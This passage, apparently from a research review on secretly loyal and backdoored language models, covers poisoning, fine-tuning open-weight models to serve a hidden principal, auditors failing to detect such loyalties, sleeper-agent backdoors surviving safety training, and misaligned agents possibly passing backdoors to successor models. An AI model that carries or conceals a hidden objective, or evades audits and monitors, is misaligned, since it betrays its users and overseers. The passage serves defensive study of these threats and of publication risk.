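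Cloud and colleagues explained this by assuming that the two models start from the same weights. In simplified form, if the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *d*, its outputs change by about *Jd*, where *J* is the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. A student trained to imitate those outputs moves its own weights roughly in the direction *JᵀJd*. The dot product of this direction with *d* is the sum of the squares of the entries of *Jd*, so it can't be negative. Imitation therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. If the models start from different weights, each has its own *J*, and the argument no longer works.

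On this account, the teacher and student must start from similar weights. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models that started from different weights. This requirement would give some protection to closed models, though not to open-weight ones, because an outsider could make a teacher from a closed model only through the developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one.

The condition that the two models be related now looks doubtful. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Its experiments used models without post-training, so they do not show that the same happens between finished assistants. But a developer can no longer assume that data from an unrelated model is safe.

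Nief and colleagues raised a different doubt about the effect, which they found to be fragile. Before training, one open-weight model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4 per cent of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 per cent of the time with no system prompt. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Cloud and colleagues had seen the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose its training procedure, so outsiders can't tell whether its service uses settings that favour transfer.

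A fondness for wolves is very different from a concealed objective, but the finding means that reading the examples is not a sufficient check, and researchers have begun to look for better ones. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used software that represents the meaning of text as numbers to compare the answers in a suspect dataset with clean answers, then looked for the topic that best explained the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 in identifying the topic of the hidden bias when they knew which model had produced the data, and 0.46 when they did not. A fine-tuning service often won't know which model produced the data, because customers needn't say where their examples come from. Lamerton and Roger also measured how well screening works on training data for narrow secret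 loyalties.

### Can an outsider install a broad objective?

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that planted web text could produce a sophisticated secret loyalty, because this may require precise changes that such an indirect method can't deliver. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Outsiders cannot observe how their data changes the model, and so cannot correct the result.
2. A narrow trigger works without correction, because the model only has to learn that one thing follows another.
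3. A broad objective needs correction, because the model has to apply it sensibly in situations that the planted data never mentioned.

If all three hold, outsiders can install narrow triggers but not broad objectives.

Outsiders who plant text in web data cannot watch the company's training run, but with enough computing power they can pretrain a small model, plant text in its data and study what happens. Hu and colleagues did much the same without assuming any knowledge of the target's training methods. Developers that publish their datasets and filters make such tests easier. The claim that outsiders work blind would be false if tests on small models turned out to predict the effect on a large company's model. It is already false for fine-tuning services, because the customer can test each version and try again.

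There is good evidence that narrow triggers need no correction, at least in small models. The gibberish backdoor worked at every size tested, and the harmful command survived clean post-training. The R1 incident adds little, since nobody has confirmed its cause. The evidence would be much weaker if a frontier developer repeated these experiments at full scale and found that its normal post-training removed the backdoors. Hu and colleagues expect the backdoors to survive, because success was still rising in the largest model they tested, but they could not afford to check.

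Far less is known about whether a broad objective needs correction. The brand preference supports the claim that it does, since even this modest bias without a trigger barely survived ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command and left open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its circumstances.

Models often generalise far beyond their training examples. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produced a model that misbehaved broadly. Banerjee and Aarne cite a model that acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in its training data. But general misbehaviour does not serve anyone in particular, and a principal needs a model that pursues their interests without revealing them.

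To overturn the claim, a team with only an outsider's access would have to install an objective that needs no trigger, then have a separate team post-train the model on clean data. It would then have to show that the model pursues the objective by suitable means in situations the planted text doesn't cover. The model should also conceal the objective when asked about it. None of the experiments described here attempted this, so the claim remains largely untested. It would become more convincing if capable teams tried this on larger models and failed.

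Fine-tuning services need to be judged separately, because their customers can correct the result. These customers are limited by the strength of the developer's checks and by how many people will use the altered version.

An attacker may also do great damage without giving the model a broad objective. The command in the experiment by Hu and colleagues was fixed, but it fetched instructions that the attacker could rewrite at any time. Once an agent had run the command, the attacker could decide what to do on each machine.

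## What access to weights or the training process adds

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on anything, test the result and try again, without anyone screening the training examples. An employee who can alter a leading developer's own model has the same freedom if colleagues don't notice, and the altered model would reach far more people. "Access to the weights" can mean either situation, but they differ in how many people have that access, how far the altered model can spread and who could stop it.

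### Who holds each position

Anyone with some skill and suitable hardware can alter an open-weight model, so nobody can count the people who could do it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights takes up about 3 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer. One with 32 billion takes up about 64 gigabytes and needs a data-centre chip, which people can rent by the hour. Fine-tuning takes more memory, but only modestly more when training a small add-on instead of all the weights. Most university groups, small companies and determined hobbyists could manage it.

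Someone who alters a copy of a model still has to get people to use it. The original is unchanged, so the alteration affects only people who download that copy or use a product built on it. A dishonest furniture supplier, for example, would have to persuade other shops to choose its version, perhaps by offering it as a free shopping assistant. If those shops then fine-tuned it for their own purposes, they might unknowingly weaken the hidden preference.

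There also appears to be no published estimate of how many employees at a leading developer can change a training run or replace a finished model. Banerjee and Aarne include junior researchers and engineers as well as executives, because junior staff handle the data, the training systems and the weights every day and attract less attention. Some people outside the company are in a similar position, since developers buy part of their training data from suppliers. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, worries most about senior executives and technical leads, partly because they will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. He also expects several states to have covert insiders at these companies by the time AI does most AI research.

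AI agents that write training code or filter training data have some of the same access. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of the flagged ones, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a misaligned agent could plausibly give its successor a backdoor. They report no such case, but a count of insiders that includes only employees is probably too low.

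A change that an insider makes to a company's model is present wherever that model is used. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, leading models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, and they write and review a large amount of working code. The change could also outlast the model. Companies increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its secret loyalty this way.

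A spy who steals a company's private weights has less access than an insider. The thief can alter the stolen copy, as anyone can alter an open-weight model they download, but the company's customers still get the original. To affect them, the thief would have to put altered weights back into the company's systems, which requires write access as well as read access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on theft because whoever obtains the weights can use and abuse the model almost without restraint.

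### A narrow loyalty in an open-weight model

Lamerton and Roger showed what someone in the first position can do. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Instruct, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to serve one particular politician. Each model was meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them if doing so would help that politician. It was meant to refuse if the user's views were not extreme or the user favoured somebody else, and otherwise to behave like an ordinary assistant.

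The loyalty appeared in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of the conversations that should have set it off, in order of model size. Lamerton and Roger tested each model on 200 such conversations, written by a different language model from those that wrote the training examples. They also measured how often each model held back when it should:

- In 200 conversations about the right politician but without the condition that sets off the loyalty, the models held back 97.5 to 98.5 per cent of the time.
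- In 100 conversations about other politicians, they held back 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

Another AI model did the grading. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 45. In the other five, the grader had wrongly reported a loyalty, so the true activation rate is probably a little below 70 per cent. On ordinary conversations, the altered models predicted text almost exactly as the originals did. A customer comparing the two on everyday tasks would have little reason to suspect anything.

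Model size made no difference to the activation rate, which suggests that an attacker does not need expensive hardware. But loyal behavior is weaker evidence of a trained loyalty in the smallest model, because the unaltered version already helped many users with extreme requests and so sometimes looked loyal.

The loyalty took much more training than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 example conversations to train it. With the same training method, a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence in response to another worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyal behaviour, which required the model to judge a user's views, identify who would benefit and then hold a suitable conversation. The 60,000 figure comes from a single project, and another team might need fewer. Producing that many examples is also less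 of an obstacle than it sounds, because language models wrote them.

### What the auditors found

The auditors had only black-box access. Lamerton and Roger gave them five levels of knowledge and first tried five static techniques, which are prompts that do not adapt to the model's answers. One was to ask the model directly about its loyalty, and another was to write the beginning of its answer and let it continue. The counts below combine the three models.

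| Level | What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what sets off this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | Level 2, plus who the principal is | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | All of the above | 52 of 450 |

Knowing the principal helped auditors more than knowing what triggers the loyalty, but even when they knew the principal, fewer than 5 per cent of answers revealed anything. Direct questions worked best at level 4, where they succeeded 10 to 17 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The statement in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* that direct questioning never succeeded is therefore true only for auditors who did not know the principal.

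Even with 450 answers, the zeros are limited evidence because the test covered a narrow set of questions. For each technique and level, there were only ten hand-written prompts, which each model answered three times. The techniques raised no false alarms about the unaltered models, but only after people checked every answer that the automatic grader flagged and rejected about a third of them.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds full conversations and adapts to the model's replies. With 20 conversations for each model at each level, Petri could not reliably tell altered models from unaltered ones at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, the loyalty appeared in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of conversations, in order of model size. But the smallest unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its conversations, so even an auditor who knew everything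 could misread the result.

The audit of the 7-billion-parameter model gave a clearer answer when Lamerton and Roger substituted four other politicians for the real principal, who stood out on three of Petri's four scores. An auditor could in principle repeat this for every plausible combination of principal and condition. With 50 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive. A leading developer might be able to afford it, but could not be sure that its list included the right combination.

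The models escaped detection partly because the loyalty often failed to appear. It appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that resembled the training examples, but less often in conversations that Petri improvised, even though Petri had been told exactly what to look for. Three further models, which Lamerton and Roger trained on data diluted with ordinary conversations, showed the loyalty even less often. It appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of their conversations in the standard test, but in 20 level 5 conversations each with Petri, one model showed it three times and the other two never did.

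An attacker needs the loyalty to appear with real users, who are no more likely than Petri to follow the pattern of the training examples. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could close the gap. The loyalty would then be more useful to the attacker, but an auditor might also find it more often, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger. The experiment shows that a model with a narrow loyalty can pass a black-box audit, as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports, but not that a model with a dependable loyalty would pass one.

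### Screening the training data

Auditors did better with the training data than with the finished model. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each conversation was. They then looked at the ones with the highest rating:

- Where poisoned conversations made up 12.5 per cent of the data, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned.
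- At 6.25 per cent, three of five were.
- At 3.125 per cent, one of three was.

With samples this small, the last result depends on a single conversation. The figures measure the share of alarms that were correct, not the share of poisoned conversations that the screen caught. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the top rating probably missed half or more of them. That may not matter much, since Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

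The poisoned conversations were easy to detect, however, because they openly encouraged violence. The same screen would classify a conversation that recommends an office chair as harmless, and other researchers have shown that more carefully prepared data can defeat screening altogether. In their conference abstract, Lamerton and Roger therefore recommend white-box audits as well as data monitoring.

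Only someone who has the training data can screen it. A developer can do this when it suspects an insider. A shop that downloads an altered model from a stranger gets the weights without the data, so it can't use the method that worked best in this experiment.

### Whether further training removes the behaviour

Safety training might remove a planted behaviour without anyone having to find it. *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 paper by the team Hubinger led, made this hope look much weaker. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment, the team built models that normally wrote secure code but wrote exploitable code when a cue appeared in the prompt. With the cue, there were up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The team then tried three remedies:

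1. fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour;
2. reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness;
3. adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it.

None of the methods tested reliably removed the backdoor, and adversarial training sometimes made it harder to find. The experiment did not measure how often anyone releases a sabotaged model.

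Several researchers later tried to build similarly durable backdoors and failed, which prompted the replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*. It used five versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, each trained to repeat a hostile phrase when a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly stopped the phrase in four, probably because the new style carried over to prompts that contained the trigger. Neither method worked on the fifth model. Training a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again brought the backdoor back, so the pirate training seemed only to have suppressed it.

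The same researchers easily removed backdoors from three models that other people had built. In some of their own runs, a backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the model and on technical choices made when installing it, and these factors sometimes had the opposite effect from the one reported in 2024. The successful removals also weakened some of the models' other abilities. The researchers conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to install than the 2024 paper suggested, though they do not call that paper wrong.

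Further training may or may not remove a backdoor, so neither developers nor attackers can rely on the outcome. Hu and colleagues' backdoors did survive further training in small models.

There is even less evidence on whether loyalties survive further training. Lamerton and Roger reported no test of this, and ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. Someone who distributes an altered open-weight model does the last round of training before release, so the change has to survive only what later users do to it. An insider who tampers with an early stage needs the change to survive everything the company does afterwards.

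### Safeguards on the training process

Researchers have installed hidden behaviours in a leading company's models, with the company's permission. The sleeper agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, as was the model that put chocolate in recipes. Whether someone could do the same without permission depends on the company's controls, which no published experiment has tested with a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne propose controls for each thing that an insider might change:

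| What an insider might change | Proposed safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Regularly compare the running weights with a digital fingerprint of the approved version; require several people to approve a release | Confirms that the approved model is running, not that it is free of hidden objectives |
| The weights during training | Save snapshots and detailed records, so that others can check or repeat the run | The weights change constantly, the records take up enormous space, and repeated runs give different results |
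| The training data | Use storage that nobody can overwrite; require several approvals for changes; record where each item came from | Slows down everyday work |
| The data filters | Divide knowledge of them between teams; plant known bad examples to check that the filters still work | Dividing the knowledge may make the filters worse and gives a few people more power |

The first safeguard would stop an insider from secretly swapping an approved model for another, but it would not help if the insider had already corrupted the approved model, because the fingerprint would match. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that post-training is the weaker point, since companies expect outsiders to poison public web data and may vet their private post-training data less carefully. An insider can also study the company's filters and prepare data to get past them.

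They are less worried about someone editing the weights directly, because they expect the damage to show up in a comparison with saved snapshots. But their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. The small edit that Microsoft's researchers described was meant to add a backdoor, not to damage the model, and might not affect general performance enough for anyone to notice. A fingerprint would reveal even the smallest change to a finished model, but a model still in training has no approved version to compare it with.

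Requiring several approvals works against a junior engineer but may fail against an executive who can overrule the approvers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends that developers trust nobody, including executives, with access to the training process by default. It also points out that an attacker with this access could corrupt the automated monitors meant to catch a disloyal model. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these controls slow research down, which discourages companies from adopting them. An author who writes that an attack "requires insider access" should therefore not assume that access is tightly controlled.

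### Five positions compared

What a person can achieve also depends on where the behaviour falls on Kwon and colleagues' two scales. A narrow trigger fixes both the cue and the response. A narrow loyalty lets the model choose when to help its principal, but only in a limited range of situations. A broad loyalty fixes only the goal, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains.

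The grades in the table are for whether training from each position can produce the behaviour in some model, not whether the attacker would get past a particular company's checks. "Demonstrated" means that a published experiment has produced the behaviour with that access or less. "Plausible" means that no experiment described here has done so, but closely related results suggest it would work. "Unsupported" means that the evidence has a large gap, though the attack may still be possible.

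| Position | Narrow trigger | Narrow loyalty | Broad loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who can only query the model | Plausible | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Contributor of public training data | Demonstrated | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Fine-tuning customer | Demonstrated | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Holder of open weights | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Plausible |
| Insider at a leading developer | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Plausible |

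Users can influence the weights only through feedback, which some companies train on. A simple trigger needs few training examples, so the row's first cell is plausible for those companies. For companies that don't train on user feedback, all three cells in the row would be unsupported.

Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues showed that someone who contributes public data can implant narrow triggers, though not in a leading company's model. Graf and colleagues produced a brand preference that came close to a narrow loyalty, but fine-tuning wore it away, so narrow loyalty is marked as only plausible for this contributor in the table.

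A fine-tuning customer could try to repeat what Lamerton and Roger did, subject to the developer's checks. The broad case is unsupported because customers have little control over how a model generalises. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, reports that a model trained only on benevolent goals adopted malevolent ones in a particular context.

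The "plausible" grades for broad loyalties are the most debatable. They rely mainly on Anthropic's chocolate model, whose hidden objective carried over to situations outside its training. That model had no principal, but there is no obvious reason why adding one would make the training impossible. Someone with open weights could attempt similar training, with less computing power and perhaps a weaker model. However, the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's model faltered in unfamiliar conversations, even though it was narrow. A few serious attempts that failed would justify changing both grades to "unsupported".

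An insider controls everything that someone with open weights controls, so the insider gets at least the same grades. It is uncertain whether the insider's change would get past the company's safeguards and survive later training.

The office-chair model belongs in the row for holders of open weights, since the university group started from public weights and did its own fine-tuning. The nearest column is narrow loyalty, although the model responds to a wider range of requests than Lamerton and Roger's models did. If it used a real supplier's name, it would fall in a cell already marked as demonstrated. A supplier copying the work with an open-weight model would need no more access than the group had, but would need an insider to do the same to a popular chatbot.

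The office-chair model would probably be easier to detect than Lamerton and Roger's models, because any request for purchasing advice can trigger it. A shop could ask the altered model and the original the same few hundred purchasing questions, then count how often each supplier came first in each model's answers. To do this, the shop would have to know which original the altered model came from and think to compare them.

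## Estimating what a publication adds for an attacker

A furniture supplier that wants to copy the office-chair model already has the access it needs, so a paper could only give it know-how. The paper's marginal uplift is the know-how that the supplier couldn't have found in earlier papers or worked out for itself. This uplift can be close to zero for a paper about an alarming attack that everyone in the field already understands, and large for a modest technical note that solves the one problem holding attackers back.

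To estimate how much a publication helps an attacker, a reviewer has to choose an attacker, a definition of success and a period of time, such as the next two years. If *p₀* is the attacker's chance of success without the publication and *p₁* is the chance with it, the uplift is *p₁* − *p₀*. If *n* similar attackers try, the publication adds about *n* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) successful attacks. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

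| Attacker | Number who try | Chance without the paper | Chance with it | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | 5 | 90% | 92% | 0.1 |
| Small firms with one machine-learning engineer | 100 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| People with no technical training | 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 1 |

Almost all the extra successes come from the small firms, which are skilled enough to use the paper but would mostly have failed without it. These successes may not cause most of the extra harm, since one corrupted model at a leading developer could do more damage than 20 biased shopping assistants. A reviewer should therefore weight each row by the harm a success would cause. Publication can also lead more people to try, because some will get the idea from the paper.

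Nobody can fill in such a table with confidence. Its main use is to make the reviewer write down a figure for *p₀*. A risk statement that covers only the severity of an attack leaves out what the paper contributes to the attack.

### What a paper can convey

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. In an essay on such hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish distinguish harmful ideas from the details of carrying them out. For research on hidden objectives, it helps to split each of these in two.

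| What the paper conveys | What it saves an attacker | Who is most likely to lack it |
|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | Spending money on a goal that may be out of reach | Well-funded groups deciding whether to start |
| Which approach works | Trying approaches that fail | Good engineers who have never done research in this field |
| The working details | Weeks of debugging and adjustment | Small firms, hobbyists and junior insiders |
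| A finished model or dataset | Training the model or writing the examples | People with little skill or computing power |

People who follow the field already know that narrow triggers and narrow loyalties are possible, but they would learn something new from a convincing demonstration of a broad loyalty. The first one might lead a government to fund its own attempt, even if the paper left out the method completely.

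Working details can matter more than researchers expect when they publish a paper. For example, other researchers have tried and failed to match the durable backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, even though that paper was public. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason. A paper loses information when it compresses the research behind it, so anyone who repeats the work has to rediscover what it omits.

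Crawford and colleagues worry about careless people as well as malicious ones. A developer could download a released model organism, overlook the warning on its page and build a product on it. Crawford and colleagues also point out that information can become dangerous later. For example, researchers put the smallpox genome online before anyone could print DNA cheaply. A method that installs a hidden objective in today's models could also become more dangerous as technology changes.

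### What attackers would learn anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose a framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote the paper after OpenAI decided in 2019 to delay releasing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay drew on arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments apply to AI. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so it is only one input to a decision about whether to publish.

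The framework begins with whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves, as an intelligence service with machine-learning researchers probably would. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging only by the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power.

A public paper would reach all attackers, whereas one attacker's private discovery would do little to help the others. People who collect jailbreaks often share them, as Pliny the Liberator does, but an intelligence service or an executive with a secretly loyal model has strong reasons to tell nobody.

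Finally, somebody else might publish the same thing anyway. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that holding the model back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard both this possibility and the argument that a paper adds only a small step to existing work. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten papers each removed a tenth of the obstacles to an attack, every group could truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the papers together removed all of the obstacles.

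The rule is sound for papers that others might write, since every group could otherwise justify publishing by saying that another group will. It is too strict for papers that already exist, because withholding a method protects nobody if an attacker can read it elsewhere. A group should count the existing literature in *p₀* but leave out its rivals' future papers. It should also check whether its own paper, even if it adds little, supplies the last step an attacker needs.

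### Who could use the knowledge

An attacker must also be able to absorb and apply a paper's contents. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this depends on whether attackers will read and understand the work, how much of what they need it provides, and how easily knowledge meant for defence can be adapted for attack.

A dishonest furniture supplier probably doesn't read machine-learning papers, but an engineer it hires might, and a detailed paper could give that engineer nearly everything needed to build a hidden objective into an open-weight model. Someone who wants to corrupt a popular chatbot would still need access to the company that develops it. An insider already has that access and may lack only the know-how. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such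 as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Attackers can also easily use defensive research, because a paper on how auditors found a hidden objective shows what gave it away.

The more capable attackers are, the more use they can make of a paper and the less they need one. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps most the people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. The small firms in the table above are in this zone. Who falls into it depends partly on what the group releases:

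- An original insight matters most to highly skilled people who narrowly missed it themselves.
- Code matters most to less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper.
- Weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training. Fine-tuning a small model is cheap, so weights for one would save an attacker effort more than money.

### Whether a defence exists and can spread

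Under the framework, the benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws do well on the last two factors because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws on their own. Publishing them after warning the maker therefore tends to favour defenders.

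Hidden objectives are hard to defend against. Further training does not reliably remove them, and developers cannot eliminate the weakness by design while models learn their behaviour from data. Screening the training data worked best for Lamerton and Roger, but it is only a partial defence.

Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of defence: securing the company's systems, auditing data, auditing models, and monitoring deployed models to block harmful actions. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will fund the work. This hurts defenders today, but it also means a paper that draws people to the problem could achieve more than it would in a crowded field.

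Whether a defence can spread depends on how the model reaches its users. A company that runs its own model can replace a corrupted version for everyone at once. If people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can update their copies for them. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only full remedy was to replace the locking system in each building.

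They tentatively conclude that publication would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than with software flaws. They argue that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which are harder to fix than code. The office-chair model fits this description because it works only if shoppers trust advice that sounds impartial, and shoppers who stopped trusting all such advice would lose something useful. But the framework only lists what to consider and doesn't measure any of it, so two reviewers could apply it to the same paper and disagree.

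### Three common reasons for calling the risk modest

Many machine-learning papers include an impact statement, a short account of the work's possible effects on society. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, use theirs to give three reasons that often appear in such statements. Both work at the UK AI Security Institute. They studied consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts. They applied seven methods of this kind to 108 model organisms built from open-weight models. The effect depended on the flaw:

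| Flaw | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad example) | 72% of 160 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) | 63% of 175 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 25% of 174 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic flaws and strengthens coherent ones. They expect scheming to be a coherent flaw, in which case consistency training might also entrench a hidden objective, but they did not test models that scheme or deceive. They acknowledge that an attacker could entrench a flaw on purpose, and call this risk modest.

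Africa and Mani argue that the attacker would first have to install the flaw by training on bad data, which is already a hostile act. But with open weights, installing the flaw may be easier than making it survive later training. If so, a way to entrench it would give the attacker what they lacked. The argument also confuses motive with ability. Marginal uplift concerns people who already mean harm, so their bad intentions are not a reason to call it small.

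The argument doesn't rule out accidents either, although it would be better suited to that. The sycophantic models in the paper learned their flaw from harmless-looking examples, and a well-meaning developer could then entrench such a flaw without noticing. The paper is largely a warning to those developers. Crawford and colleagues count the lack of such warnings among the drawbacks of secrecy, since people continue with risky work when nobody tells them about the risk.

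Africa and Mani also say that the value to defenders "substantially outweighs" the attacker's advantage, without estimating either. The claim depends on defenders hearing of the result, being able to act on it, and benefiting when they do. These assumptions are reasonable for sycophancy, because a developer only has to test for it both before and after consistency training. They fail when no available test would reveal the flaw. Africa and Mani knew which flaw each model had and used a test designed for it, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective can't do.

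Their last argument for publishing is that leading developers have probably seen these effects in internal evaluations, so publication would help outsiders catch up. They cite no evidence for this. If it is true, the paper would teach little to insiders at those companies or to the companies themselves, which have the most users to protect. The benefit would go mainly to independent auditors and smaller developers, but outside attackers would catch up too. An author who makes this argument and also claims that defenders gain more than attackers should specify which defenders would benefit.

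The conclusion is probably still right for this paper, for reasons that the impact statement leaves out. All seven methods were already public, so the paper mainly adds knowledge of which flaws they entrench. An attacker also could not count on the effect. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without instruction training, but the average change was close to zero in versions with it. The impact statement would have been more convincing if it had named a likely attacker and compared what that attacker could do before and after reading the paper.

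### What AI agents change

Leaving out implementation details protects less if an AI agent can work them out. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Four AI agents were given each paper, whatever its authors had released, and one result to reproduce.

| What the authors had released | Share of papers that the best agent reproduced |
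|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code, though the data were public | 15% |

Missing code was a handicap, though papers released without code may also be harder to follow. *From Reproduction to Replication* avoids this problem by removing different amounts of code from the same projects. Agents' success fell quickly as more code was removed. They also did much better with several attempts than with one. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed only one attempt per paper, but at about $12 a run, an attacker could afford many more.

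These percentages may understate what an attacker could do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The strongest agent overall used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model that an attacker could run privately, so no company could refuse the work. An attacker may also not need to match the published figure, and this agent achieved at least a partial result on 22 of the 33 papers that came without weights. However, repeating an experiment is easier than adapting its method to another model and purpose.

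Agents can also learn to fill in what a paper omits. Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday, based on a 27-billion-parameter model, to recreate figures from papers within an hour without seeing the originals. Faraday decides what to try and hands the coding to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On papers about AI for science, a field absent from its training, an AI judge preferred Faraday's work to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 per cent of tasks, though the average advantage was small, at 6 to 8 per cent. The judge also gave credit for scaled-down experiments and good scientific practice, so the scores are not rates of successful replication.

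Agents do much worse when nobody tells them which approach works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The agents did all the research engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, left more than half of the money unspent and produced papers that the original authors rejected. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

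Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also planned further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. For now, their result suggests that an attacker who relies on agents has more trouble finding an approach than carrying it out. If so, a paper that explains which approach works would provide the more valuable part, even without code. Repeating a method after reading about it has become easier, but the success rate without code is still only 15 per cent. If agents learn to find good approaches themselves, *p₀* will rise and each new paper will add less for attackers, although the overall danger will be greater.

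Authors who withhold code also have to consider that other people's agents may soon publish an implementation. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a guide for coding agents in a community effort to reproduce the main claims of every paper from that year's ICML, another leading conference. Africa and Mani's paper falls within its scope, though they had already released their code. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or about 12 per cent. They recorded their work in logbooks that others can inspect.

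A research group can use AI agents to estimate uplift before it publishes. In an isolated environment, it could ask one agent to build the model from earlier papers alone and another to build it from those papers plus the draft. The difference in their success rates over repeated attempts would be a rough estimate of *p₁* − *p₀* for an attacker with money but little expertise. The group would need to repeat the test as agents improve.

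### The office-chair method

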